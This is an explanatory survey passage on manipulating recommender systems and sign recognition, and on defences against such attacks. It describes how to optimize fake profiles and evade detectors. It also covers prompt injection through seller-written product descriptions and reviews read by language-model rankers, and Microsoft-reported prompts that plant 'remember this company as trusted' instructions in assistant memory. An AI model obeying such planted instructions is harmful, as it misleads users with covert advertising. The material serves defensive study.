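An attacker can compute fake profiles that suit a particular recommender instead of relying on a simple recipe. In matrix factorization, the predicted interest of user u in item t is p_u · q_t. Suppose a fake user f interacts with the target, and training reduces the squared error (1 − p_f · q_t)². One gradient step with learning rate η moves the target's vector q_t towards the fake user's vector p_f, and a genuine user's score for the target rises by

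2η (1 − p_f · q_t)(p_u · p_f).

Suppose a genuine user has the vector (1, 0), the target has (0.1, 0.8) and η = 0.1. A fake user at (0.9, 0.1), whose tastes are close to the genuine user's, raises the genuine user's score for the target from 0.10 to about 0.25, while a fake user at (0, 1) does not change it. The fake user's other interactions determine p_f, and therefore which genuine users the attack reaches.

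This example covers a single step with all other vectors fixed. In reality the platform retrains the whole model, so the attacker faces a problem with two levels:

minimize over F: A(θ*(F)), where θ*(F) minimizes L(θ, D) + L(θ, F), and |F| ≤ m.

As before, F is the set of fake profiles, D the genuine data and m the limit on fake users. L is the platform's training loss. The platform's training is the lower level, and the attacker's choice of profiles is the upper one. A is a smooth substitute for the hit ratio, which is no use as a guide because it stays the same until the target enters somebody's list. Wang and Du (2025), in *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles*, use

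A = −Σ_u log [ exp(s_ut) / Σ_j exp(s_uj) ],

where s_uj is the predicted score of item j for user u. This loss falls as the target's score rises compared with those of other items, even if the target is still far down the list.

An exact solution would take far too long. With ten fake users and a catalogue of 20,679 books, the attacker can switch any of 206,790 interactions on or off. Retraining once to test each switch, at one minute per run, would take 144 days and improve the profiles by only one step. Attackers use an approximate procedure instead:

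1. Train a surrogate recommender on public data together with the current fake profiles.
2. Compute the attack loss A for genuine users.
3. Trace that loss back through one or more training steps to find how each fake interaction affects it, treating the interactions as continuous numbers.
4. Change the interactions in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Convert them back to permitted values, such as whole stars or a simple yes or no, and repeat.

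In step 3, going back through more training steps gives a better estimate but takes more memory and time. Wang and Du describe retraining the surrogate after each batch of profiles and tracing the loss through a single further step. They report comparable results from a version that needs less computation because it keeps the surrogate frozen between batches. Their fake users have attributes such as age, gender and occupation as well as ratings, because a recommender that uses these attributes may be unable to make full use of a profile without them. The attack copies the attributes from real users and generates ratings to match.

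Fang, Yang and colleagues (2018) used optimization to attack recommenders that represent users and items as a graph. When fake users made up 1% of all users, the system recommended the target item to 580 times as many genuine users in some scenarios. This ratio can make the change sound larger than it is. If the system had originally recommended the item to one user in 10,000, for example, the attack would have raised that to 5.8% of users.

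### Promoting one item through another

On a platform with a million users, an attack that needs 1% of the user base requires 10,000 accounts. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this to 0.05% to 0.1%, or 500 to 1,000 accounts. Their attack promotes a "trigger" item that appeals more than the target item to the people the attacker wants to reach, and links the target to it.

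Suppose an attacker wants a recommender to suggest a beekeeping manual to people who buy gardening books. A few fake accounts may not be enough to do this directly, but may be able to promote a gardening book that already suits those buyers. If the same accounts also buy the manual, the recommender learns to associate the two books and may start suggesting the manual as well.

To find a trigger, the attacker runs one round of optimization for each candidate on a surrogate and picks the item whose attack loss falls most. Trying all 20,679 books in one dataset took about 3.4 hours. Restricting the search to the 500 most popular took eight minutes and kept 95.5% of the hit ratio. The attacker then optimizes the fake profiles for both items at once, with the combined loss

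α · A_target + (1 − α) · A_trigger.

Mao and colleagues set α to 0.5 in their main tests, one of which used Amazon book data with 21,965 users and a matrix-factorization recommender. Without an attack, the target appeared in nobody's top 20. Five fake accounts raised the hit ratio to 0.38%, and ten (0.1%) raised it to 1.14%. With the same numbers of accounts, an earlier attack that promotes the target directly stayed at zero. The percentages of fake users refer to the half of the user base on which the attacker prepared the profiles, so fake accounts make up an even smaller share of all users.

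A hit ratio of 1.14% is still very few people. The attacker aimed at one of ten groups of users with similar tastes, and every non-zero result for that group is a multiple of 0.0952%, or one user in 1,050. This suggests that ten accounts put the target in the lists of about 12 people, and five accounts put it in the lists of four. When the attacker aimed at a random third of users instead, the hit ratios fell to 0.40% and 0.01%, because people with different tastes have no trigger in common.

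The results on MovieLens, a set of film ratings, are harder to interpret because the hit ratio varied even without an attack, from 5.36% in one set of runs to 5.82% in the other. In the smallest test, adding one fake user apparently raised it from 5.82% to 6.20%, but chance alone could explain a gain of that size.

The profiles also worked on recommenders designed differently from the surrogate. On the Amazon books, ten accounts reached 0.76% on each of two neural-network recommenders. All three systems learn from the same purchases, so a false association between two books can mislead any of them. Mao and colleagues warn that these offline tests do not show how well the attack would work on a large commercial platform, where the accounts would also have to get past registration checks and fraud detection.

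### Reviews written by a language model

Some recommenders use the text of reviews to learn what a product is like and what a customer cares about. A fake account that leaves only star ratings gives such a system little information. Yang, Li and colleagues built an attack called RAGAN that adds reviews written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

RAGAN starts from the profiles of real users. It prefers users who have rated many items, including some similar to the target, but have not rated the target itself. A neural network produces a variation of each profile, gives the target the highest rating and keeps only as many items as an average user rates. For each remaining item, RAGAN finds products that look similar and retrieves three genuine reviews of them with the same star rating. The language model uses these reviews as examples, together with the item's picture and description, to write a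 review from a randomly chosen point of view, such as that of a buyer who cares about price. RAGAN then uses feedback from a surrogate recommender and a detector of fake profiles to produce the next version.

The main test of reviews used DeepCoNN, a recommender that learns from review text, and data on musical instruments. Before the attack, the target item appeared in nobody's top ten recommendations.

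| Attack and data | Fake users | List length | Hit ratio before | Hit ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndirectAD, Amazon books | 5 (0.05%) | 20 | 0% | 0.38% |
| IndirectAD, Amazon books | 10 (0.1%) | 20 | 0% | 1.14% |
| RAGAN, musical instruments | About 7 (0.5%) | 10 | 0% | 33.2% |
| RAGAN, musical instruments | About 14 (1%) | 10 | 0% | 40.5% |
| RAGAN, musical instruments | About 43 (3%) | 10 | 0% | 56.2% |

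The tests differ in almost every respect, so the table does not show that RAGAN is the better attack. The musical instrument shop had only 900 products, so a random product had a 1.1% chance of being in a top-ten list, compared with 0.1% for a top-20 list from the book catalogue. RAGAN's fake users also made up a larger share of the total, and the two attacks were tested on different recommenders.

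Both datasets are very sparse, averaging about 11 reviews per instrument and about eight interactions per book, so a handful of fake accounts can double the recommender's data on an item. On a large platform, the same handful would be a tiny share of a best-seller's thousands of ratings. RAGAN was less effective on a set of Yelp reviews with more data per user, where 3% fake users gave a hit ratio of 26.0%.

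The quality of the reviews seems to matter. An earlier attack by the same group, which wrote its reviews with the much older GPT-2, reached 39.9% on the musical instruments with 3% fake users. RAGAN reached almost the same result, 40.6%, when its language model wrote without genuine reviews as examples. With the examples it reached 56.2%, so most of the gain came from them rather than from the newer model. An attacker who could see only half the ratings and reviews still reached 52.1%.

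Fake reviews may also persuade the people who read them, which would increase sales without changing the ranking. Yang, Li and colleagues did not test this on shoppers. To judge the attack's stealth, they used a language model to assess how natural the text was and RAGAN's own detector to assess how closely the fake profiles resembled real ones. They did not assess whether a platform's fraud team would catch the fakes.

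### Altered product pictures

A new product has no ratings or clicks, so some recommenders also use its picture. A simple visually aware recommender computes

s_ui = p_u · q_i + v_u · E f(x_i),

where f(x_i) is a vector that an image encoder produces from the picture x_i, E is a matrix that reduces it to a few visual features, and v_u describes the user's taste in those features. The first term comes from behaviour and the second from the picture. For a new product the first term contains little information, and the second can decide its place in the list.

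Sellers choose their products' pictures, which gives them an opportunity for evasion. As in the attacks on commercial multimodal models, a seller can make small changes to a picture so that its encoding resembles that of a popular product's picture. Shoppers still see the seller's own handbag, but the recommender scores it as though it looked like a best-seller. Suppose a product needs a score of 2.0 to enter a user's top ten, and gets 1.2 from behaviour and 0.5 from its picture. If the altered picture raises the second part to 0.9, the total becomes 2.1 and the product enters the top ten.

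The seller doesn't need fake accounts or access to the training data, and the effect can begin as soon as the platform encodes the new picture. But users with different tastes all see the same picture, so copying one best-seller may lower the product's score for some of them. The platform may also resize and compress the upload, which can destroy small changes. The earlier results on GPT, Claude and Gemini make it plausible that a seller could prepare the picture on a public encoder, but those tests measured how the models described pictures, not how a recommender ranked products.

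A seller can also influence the score with an ordinary photograph. Copying the background, lighting and pose of a best-seller's picture moves the encoding in the same direction as a hidden change would. A platform can hardly forbid this, even if it has the same effect on the recommendation list.

### Altered text

A platform can also use a language model to rank products. In one arrangement, the prompt lists the customer's past purchases, followed by the titles and descriptions of perhaps 20 candidate products, which the model then puts in order. Sellers write the descriptions, so each seller controls part of the prompt.

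A seller can exploit this by rewording a product's description. Starting from "steel water bottle, 750 ml", the seller tries many versions on a surrogate model, with invented customers and competing products, and keeps the one that ranks highest most often. It may be an ordinary sentence that no reader would find suspicious. A cruder method is to add an instruction to rank the product first, like the written signs that redirected the robot car in an earlier section. An instruction can have a larger effect if the model follows it, but a filter or a person can recognize it more easily.

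Like an altered picture, altered text takes effect without retraining. But it affects only rankings in which the product is a candidate, and an earlier stage of the system usually chooses the candidates. Qiao and colleagues note that industrial recommenders still rely mainly on models trained on user behaviour, especially where a system must narrow down a very large catalogue. If such a model never selects the product, the altered text has no effect, so a seller might have to combine it with fake clicks.

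Sellers cannot edit a competitor's product description, but they can post reviews of the product. If the platform includes reviews or a summary of them in the recommender's prompt, an attacker can use that text to lower the product's ranking.

### Prompts that ask an assistant to remember a company

People also ask general-purpose AI assistants what to buy and whom to trust. Several assistants store facts about a user and use them in later conversations. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to plant recommendations in this memory, a practice it called "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

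The companies used "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites and links in emails. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a message already filled in. The message contains the request for a summary that the user expects, but also an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to cite it in future. The most aggressive messages contained a whole advertisement. Anyone can add such buttons to a site with free software such as CiteMET.

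Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found more than 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries. All the senders were real businesses, and several of the prompts concerned health or finance. The practice had therefore spread beyond a few experiments, but the sample doesn't measure how common it is on the web as a whole.

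These figures count attempts. Microsoft did not measure how many people clicked, how often an assistant stored the instruction, or whether any recommendation changed as a result. Using a fictional website, it showed that an assistant could save the site as a trusted source. Its story of a finance chief who signs a contract because of a planted memory is hypothetical. Microsoft says effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own assistant, Copilot.

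Despite the name, this is not poisoning in the sense used so far, because it does not change the model's parameters or affect other users. It is closer to an older attack on personal recommendations, which Yang, Gong and Cai attribute to Xing and colleagues. In that attack, a malicious web page made a visitor's browser send background requests to YouTube, Amazon or Google, which added false entries to the visitor's history. In both cases the attacker has to reach each victim separately, but a button that people click willingly makes this easier. The victim can undo the damage by deleting the entry, if they think to look for it.

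## How can a recommender resist manipulation?

A platform can find fake accounts and delete their data, train its recommender so that fake data has less influence, or combine many recommenders in a way that provably limits what a few fake accounts can change. Each defence assumes something about the attacker, such as how many accounts they have or how closely those accounts resemble real users.

### Finding fake accounts

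Some detectors look for unusual ratings. PCA-VarSelect uses principal component analysis to compress each user's ratings into a few numbers, then looks for profiles that differ from the rest. It assumes the attacker cannot imitate genuine users closely. Other detectors assume fake accounts behave alike. GAGE groups similar accounts into clusters, DGA-MFCA looks for accounts with coordinated ratings, and CBS traces suspicious behaviour from one account to others.

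Platforms can also look for links between accounts, such as a shared IP address, device or payment card. If twenty accounts on one phone all praise the same kettle, they are suspicious even if their ratings look natural. This method works only if the attacker lacks a separate identity for each account, and it can wrongly flag students who share a connection in a hall of residence. The rating datasets in the tests below do not include data on these links.

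In *SemanticShield*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested the four detectors against six attacks on three datasets, with one fake account for every 100 genuine ones. The table shows the average share of fake accounts caught, followed by the share of genuine accounts wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Film ratings (MovieLens-1M) | News (MIND) | Clothing (Amazon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-VarSelect | 21.4% / 16.8% | 34.2% / 44.2% | 26.4% / 31.7% |
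| GAGE | 40.3% / 24.9% | 83.3% / 5.3% | 88.9% / 6.5% |
| DGA-MFCA | 58.9% / 10.1% | 81.4% / 17.1% | 65.0% / 7.7% |
| CBS | 95.0% / 1.6% | 86.4% / 1.7% | 76.9% / 1.8% |

Detection rates varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. On the film ratings, GAGE caught every popular-item profile but none of the random ones. PCA-VarSelect caught 75% of the popular-item profiles and none from the four attacks that use machine learning. Even CBS, the steadiest of the four detectors, caught only 27% of the fake profiles in one attack on the clothing data.

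### What detection does to honest users

Like the detectors of model copying described earlier, a fake-account detector can flag more honest people than attackers. Suppose 1% of 10,000 accounts are fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest:

- It catches 0.90 × 100 = 90 fake accounts.
- It flags 0.02 × 9,900 = 198 honest accounts.
- The honest share of flagged accounts is 198 / (90 + 198), or about 69%.

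If only 0.1% of the accounts are fake, the honest share of flagged accounts rises to 96%. In CBS's results on the clothing data, about 70% of flagged accounts are honest, so the example is realistic. A platform that deletes every flagged account would therefore mostly punish honest customers. Asking for a phone number or leaving the account's ratings out of the next training run does less harm. But Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* that filtering inevitably removes some normal data.

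An attacker who knows the detector can change the behaviour it looks for. Mao and colleagues tested a simple detector for their own attack, in which fake accounts interact with both a trigger item and the target. The attacker can respond by having only some accounts interact with both. With five fake accounts, the attack's success didn't rise or fall steadily as that share changed, partly because five accounts allow only a few possible shares. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) report in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* that a coordinated group of fake accounts made representative detectors less effective by changing roles and slowing down when the platform seemed to be suppressing them.

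Li and colleagues' comparison used fixed attacks on public datasets, so it didn't test attackers who adapt or performance on a live platform. The YouTube experiment described earlier provides some evidence from live use, because its fake visits got past the site's defences.

### Giving suspicious data less weight

A platform can keep a suspicious account's data but reduce its influence on training:

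minimize over θ: Σ_u c_u L_u(θ),

where L_u is the training loss on user u's data and c_u is a weight between 0 and 1 that falls as the account looks more suspicious. In the earlier example, three genuine neighbours gave a film a predicted rating of 2.3 stars, and five fake ones raised it to 4.0. If each fake counts one-tenth as much as a genuine neighbour, the prediction is (7 + 0.1 × 25) / (3 + 0.5), or 2.7.

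Reducing the influence of suspicious accounts still depends on telling fake users from genuine ones, but mistakes do less harm than they would if the accounts were removed. A genuine user with unusual tastes keeps their account and loses only some influence over recommendations, including their own.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, tested GraphRfi, a system that reduces suspected users' influence during training. It reduced the attack's hit ratio in eight of 11 tests with a matrix-factorization recommender, by at most about a fifth, and increased it in the other three. Without an attack, it also lowered recall (the share of relevant items that the system recommends) from 11.4% to 10.4% on check-ins from the social network Gowalla. The researchers write that GraphRfi works best against random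 profiles, which resemble its training data, but their figures do not show this consistently.

### Adversarial training on embeddings

Adversarial training needs no list of suspects. It moves the user and item vectors, also called embeddings, in the most harmful direction within a limit ε, and then minimizes

L(Θ) + λ L(Θ + Δ), where Δ maximizes L(Θ + Δ) subject to ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here Θ contains all the embeddings, and λ sets the weight of the second term. Suppose a user's vector is (1, 0), the vector of an item they liked is (0.9, 0.2), and another item's vector is (0.5, 0.4). The scores are 0.9 and 0.5. Moving each item's vector by 0.1 in the worst direction changes the scores to 0.8 and 0.6, halving the gap. Training is meant to widen the gap so that the liked item stays ahead after such a change.

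The standard version, Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR), uses the same limit for every user. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024), by the same researchers, argues that this can worsen recommendations for users an attack does not reach, who are the majority. Its PamaCF method instead sets each user's limit by the length of their vector. A user with a vector of average length gets half the maximum limit, and one with a vector twice as long gets 73%.

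The table shows the hit ratio, in per cent, of unpopular target items in top-50 lists. Without an attack, it was zero.

| Data and attack | No defence | GraphRfi | APR | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, random | 0.148 | 0.159 | 0.201 | 0.070 |
| Gowalla, popular-item | 0.120 | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.064 |
| Gowalla, optimized (DP) | 0.201 | 0.174 | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| Gowalla, optimized (Rev) | 0.246 | 0.206 | 0.261 | 0.079 |
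| MIND, random | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.083 | 0.012 |
| MIND, popular-item | 0.169 | 0.189 | 0.068 | 0.016 |
| MIND, optimized (DP) | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.000 |

APR made four of these seven attacks more successful, though the results varied so much between runs that only the increase for random profiles on MIND is clear. PamaCF reduced the success of all seven. Zhang and colleagues give its average improvement over the best competing defence as 44.92% in one place and 49.92% in another, and their individual results average about 49%. The attacks were weak to begin with, reaching at most one user in 400, so these tests do not show how well PamaCF would work against an attack that reaches a third of users.

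Adversarial training did not reduce accuracy here, although it usually does for image classifiers. Without an attack, PamaCF raised recall on Gowalla from 11.4% to 13.5%, and the average relative increase in recall was 13.84%. Zhang and colleagues also prove that adversarial training reduces errors with or without fake users, but only in a simplified system with one item and a small enough ε.

None of the attackers in the PamaCF tests knew the recommender's architecture or parameters, and none designed fake profiles to defeat PamaCF. All the tests used public datasets, and the paper reports no results from live use.

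### Why moving embeddings differs from adding fake users

In adversarial training for images, the developer makes the same kind of change that the attacker will make. In a recommender, the attacker adds clicks or ratings, which change the embeddings when the platform trains on them. Adversarial training that changes the embeddings directly only approximates this attack.

- **Size.** In the earlier example of one training step, a fake user with the vector (0.9, 0.1) moved the target's vector by about 0.15. Ten identical fake users would move it about 1.5 in the same step. The limit ε does not correspond to any particular number of accounts.
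- **Direction.** The training looks for changes that increase the total loss across all users and items. A seller wants to promote one item, which may barely affect that total.
- **Possible changes.** The training can move every vector independently, whereas fake users can move them only through the interactions they add. Some of the disturbances that the model learns to resist may therefore be impossible for an attacker to produce.
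- **Persistence.** If the fake profiles are already in the data, both terms of the loss include them. The model then learns to keep the false preferences stable too, which might help explain why APR sometimes made attacks more successful.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in their proof by letting the attacker insert ready-made user vectors. They consider this equivalent to choosing interactions in a system with many items, but a real attacker has to find interactions that produce those vectors after training. *Towards Robust Recommender Systems via Triple Cooperative Defense* (2022) cites evidence that perturbing a model's parameters does not protect well against poisoning. Its method instead trains three models together and adds their predicted ratings to the training data to counteract the fake ratings.

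Generating fake profiles during training would match the real attack more closely, but the developer would then face the same computationally demanding two-level problem as the attacker.

### Certificates against a limited number of fake users

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, wanted to end the cycle in which each new defence prompts an attack that gets around it. Their method works with any recommender algorithm:

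1. Choose s users at random and train a recommender on their ratings alone.
2. Let it recommend one or more items to each of those users.
3. Repeat with many random groups of users.
4. Give each user the N items that received the most votes.

A fake user can affect only the groups that include them. MovieLens-100k has 943 users, and Jia and colleagues used groups of 200 users by default. With one fake user, 79% of the possible groups contain only genuine users. This falls to 49% with three fakes and 9% with ten.

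The certificate guarantees that at least r items from a chosen set stay in the user's top N, whatever ratings up to e fake users give. The set can be the original recommendations or items the user is known to like. If n is the number of genuine users and n′ = n + e, the share of votes that fake users can add is at most

σ = (s / n′) · C(n′, s) / C(n, s) − s / n,

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s users from n, and vote shares are on the scale used before the attack. With three fake users in the example, σ is about 0.22. This is more than all the votes a user originally receives, because each recommender serves only the users in its own group, or 21% of them.

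The certificate can still give a guarantee because the attacker has to divide those votes among several items. To remove every liked item from a list of ten, the attacker must lift ten other items above the liked item with the highest vote share. Suppose that item has a vote share of 0.05 and the ten others average 0.01. The attacker can raise their average to at most (0.10 + 0.22) / 10 = 0.032, which is still below 0.05, so at least one liked item stays on the list.

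*Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) gives a tighter certificate by assuming that each fake user can rate only a limited number of items. Its method randomly removes users and ratings before training. The table shows the average number of liked items that each method guarantees in a top-ten list on MovieLens-100k.

| Fake users | PORE | Node-aware bi-smoothing, at most ten ratings per fake user |
|---|---|---|
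| 0 | 2.03 | 2.09 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

With ten fake users, only about 1% of the number of genuine users, both guarantees are almost zero. Limiting each fake user to ten ratings is also restrictive, since genuine users in this dataset rated 106 films on average. The figures are minimum guarantees, so a real attack might do much less damage.

PORE loses little accuracy when there is no attack. With an item-based recommender on MovieLens-100k, users liked 33.3% of the items PORE recommended, compared with 33.1% for a single recommender. PORE's main drawback is the computation it needs. Jia and colleagues trained 100,000 recommenders by default to estimate the vote shares, but only 1,000 for a dataset of ten million ratings. On a platform with a million users, training 100,000 recommenders on 1,000 users each would give each user votes from only about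 100 recommenders, so the estimates would be imprecise.

PORE's certificate covers an attacker who knows the algorithm, its parameters and every genuine rating, as long as the number of fake users stays within the limit. It does not cover a seller's usual goal of promoting one product. If nine of a user's ten recommendations are guaranteed to stay, the seller can still take the tenth place. Jia and colleagues leave to future work a limit on how many users see a promoted item. Calculating the certificate also requires clean ratings, which a platform already under attack may not have. Both papers tested their certificates on public film ratings, not on a live service.

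### Reading the items with a language model

The detectors described so far analyze which items an account rated, but not what those items are. A fake account might rate baby shoes, motorcycle gloves and formal gowns, which have no apparent connection. Li and colleagues use a language model to look for such inconsistencies. They assume that attackers choose items for their effect on the recommender, which leaves a history that makes little sense to a reader.

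The first stage, which takes little compute, flags accounts that closely resemble another account or have rated an unusually large share of unpopular items, and treats the rest as genuine. In the second stage, a language model classifies each flagged account as fake or genuine, using the titles and descriptions of the items in the account's history and background information on normal behaviour.

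Li and colleagues first had Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate each account from 1 to 5. They then used reinforcement learning to train a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to answer "Real" or "Fake", and called the result SemanticShield. The training rewarded correct answers, clear reasoning and agreement between the reasoning and the answer, and it penalized missed fakes more than false alarms.

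| Detector | MovieLens-1M: caught / false alarms | MIND | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 92.7% / 0.72% | 86.1% / 0.97% | 91.6% / 2.29% |
| SemanticShield | 100% / 0.07% | 99.4% / 0.24% | 99.7% / 0.51% |

SemanticShield did far better than the four older detectors, but it had trained on examples of all six attacks in this test. Its results on two attacks it had not seen, GOAT and FedRecAttack, are good evidence that it learned more than patterns specific to those six. It caught 96.7% to 100% of the fake accounts from these two attacks, with false-alarm rates of at most 0.51%.

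SemanticShield was probably tested on only about 60 fake accounts per attack, since its detection rates on individual attacks are all multiples of one in 60. A detector that catches all 60 could still miss one in 20 in the long run. False alarms also remain a problem when fakes are rare. At the rates measured on the clothing data, about a third of flagged accounts would be genuine if there were one fake for every 100 genuine accounts, and 84% would be if there were one for every 1,000.

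Li and colleagues report that after they removed the flagged accounts, recommendation quality stayed close to its level without an attack. They measured quality by whether the system recommended items that users had chosen. This measure does not show how often the promoted items still appeared.

Neither of the two unseen attacks was adaptive, because neither used knowledge of SemanticShield. An attacker who knew the method could keep each account below the first stage's thresholds, so that the language model never examined it. They could also choose items that make sense together and check the resulting histories on their own copy of SemanticShield, since its code is public. The tests did not include Wang and Du's attack, which gives fake users plausible personal attributes, or the attack that adds reviews written by a language model. A seller might also put instructions to the detector in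 a product description, because the second stage reads that text. Li and colleagues report no tests on a live platform.

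## Why do attack results on a model differ from results on the whole system?

A system's other components can keep a model's mistake from mattering or make it worse, depending on how they use the model's output. If a car stores every stop sign it detects, its detector can miss a sign in most frames without consequence. A mail service that picks a virus scanner based on one model's answer may let malware through because of a single mistake.

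### Published attacks on four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published attacks that hide road signs also work on cars on sale to the public. They borrowed or rented four recent models from best-selling US brands. To protect the manufacturers, they list five candidates, including a Tesla Model 3 and a Toyota Camry, but don't say which four they tested.

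The researchers used sticker patches from three earlier papers, RP2, SIB and FTE. On printed signs, these attacks had already worked against research models other than the ones they were made for. None of the three had public code, so the researchers rebuilt them, and the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the published ones or better on the original models. They computed each patch on two surrogate detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Two cars recognized stop signs and three recognized 25 mph speed-limit signs, with one car doing both. Three attacks, two surrogates and these five recognition functions make 30 combinations.

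The researchers drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it. The car had to display a stop sign at some point before passing it, and a speed limit as it passed the sign, because the cars show a new limit only then. All the cars displayed every unaltered sign.

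| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Car 1, stop sign | Car 2, stop sign | Car 2, speed limit | Cars 3 and 4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 12 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 12 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 12 |

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack had no effect. The other two, RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLO v5, hid the stop sign from Car 2 in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The original rates were also a poor predictor of which attack would work. FTE had the highest rate but failed every time, although its inventors had reported success on an unnamed commercial car.

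The 51.6% comes from earlier papers, which generally averaged success over video frames from research models, while the 6.67% comes from the new test, which counted complete drives past a sign. The drop therefore reflects both the difficulty of fooling an unknown model and the effect of everything the car does after detection.

Wang and colleagues also ran each combination only three times. At 95% confidence, an attack that succeeds in all three runs could have a true success rate as low as 37%, and one that fails in all three could have a rate as high as 63%. The researchers argue that more runs would probably have changed little, because the car has many chances to detect the sign on every drive and the outcome never varied. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by all five candidate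 brands, though they tested only one car model from each of four.

### Signs kept in memory

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars were storing signs. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, took it away, waited 20 to 60 seconds and then drove the car past the spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 treated the sign as still there in every trial. Ordinary object tracking keeps a lost object for about three seconds at most, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its position.

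With such a memory, one correct detection is enough to defeat a hiding attack. This could explain many of the failed attacks, but not all. Although Car 1 showed no evidence of memory in any trial, every attack on it failed, and two attacks hid stop signs from Car 2 every time even though that car does remember them. The researchers therefore call memory only "one potential major factor". Some attacks may not have transferred to the cars' detectors. The dashboard display looks the same whether an attack failed to transfer or the detector missed the sign in most frames but found it in one.

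If memory protected the cars, their low speed also matters because it gave them more time to detect each sign. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 m at 5 mph, compared with 3.7 seconds at an ordinary road speed of 30 mph. Some of the failed attacks might therefore work at normal speed.

### Succeeding every time or only once

Suppose a car has N separate moments at which it could detect and store a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others. A hiding attack has to succeed at all of them, while an attacker who wants the car to report a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only once:

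P(sign stays hidden) = p^N

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose a car's vision system has 20 independent chances to detect a sign on each drive, and one detection is enough for the system to register it. An attack that hides a real sign 90% of the time at each moment would keep it hidden for the whole drive on only 12% of drives, while an attack that produces a false sign 10% of the time at each moment would succeed on 88% of drives. A test that averaged over frames would wrongly rank the hiding attack as more effective.

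Wang and colleagues use a more detailed version, in which the success rate varies with distance and the number of moments depends on speed. Let d be the distance over which the car can normally detect the sign, v its speed and t the shortest time in which it can store a sign. The car then has d/(vt) moments. The researchers divide the road into n equal stretches, measure the attack's success rate f_i in each, and calculate

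SysHA = Π_i f_i^(d/(nvt))

SysAA = 1 − Π_i (1 − f_i)^(d/(nvt)),

where SysHA is the estimated success rate for hiding a sign and SysAA the one for making a false sign appear. If every stretch has the same rate p, these formulas reduce to the simple ones with N = d/(vt). Over 30 m at 30 mph, 20 moments correspond to a storage time of about 0.11 seconds.

The cars' actual storage time is unknown. The memory test showed only that one second was enough for storage, so the researchers averaged their results over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds from 25 to 35 mph. Over 30 m at 25 mph, a hiding attack with 90% success at each moment works on 75% of drives if the storage time is 1 second, but on only 0.3% if it is 0.05 seconds.

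Both versions also assume that the moments are independent, but neighbouring frames look alike, so an attack that fails in one is likely to fail in the next. If each attack either succeeded at all 20 moments or failed at all 20, the hiding attack in the example would work on 90% of drives and the false sign on 10%, the same as their average success rates per frame. The real rates probably lie between these figures and those calculated by assuming independence.

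The detailed version has the advantage of capturing weak spots. If an attack always fails on one half of the approach and always works on the other, its average is 50%, but it never hides a sign and always produces a false one. The researchers measured printed stop signs and found large drops for hiding attacks:

| Hiding attack | Average over frames | Estimate with memory (SysHA) |
|---|---|---|
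| RP2, on the model it was designed for | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB, on the model it was designed for | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE, on the model it was designed for | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| Average of all three, on six other models | 39.1% | 12.6% |

RP2 loses so much mainly because it hid the sign in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 m.

False signs followed the opposite pattern. On the model it was designed for, SIB's false-sign version had a frame-level success rate about a third that of its hiding version. With memory taken into account, its estimated success rate was 87.6%, compared with 45.1% for hiding. On the six other models, the estimates were 64.2% for false signs and 12.4% for hiding. These estimates were calculated from research models. The drives in commercial cars tested only hiding attacks, so they do not show whether false signs would fool the same cars.

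### From a missed sign to the brakes

A car can show a stop sign on its dashboard without braking for it. In an earlier study, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) followed stop-sign attacks through tracking, planning and braking. They printed attacked signs, filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m along the path a car would take, and measured how often four detectors found the sign at each distance. They then ran a simulated car and randomly deleted the sign from its detector's output to match the measured rates. The car used a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and a speed controller from OpenPilot.

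None of the attacks made the car cross the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph, although the most effective one hid the sign in 71.2% of frames. The attacks worked best from far away, before the car needed to brake. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 m to stop, and the detector YOLO v3 still found the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m.

The tracker also drops an object only after several misses in a row. Suppose it takes six misses, and each is independent. An attack that hides the sign in half the frames has a 1.6% chance of hiding it in any given six consecutive frames. If the attack hides the sign in 90% of frames, the chance is 53%. Improving an attack at the right distance can therefore affect the car much more than it affects the detector's average.

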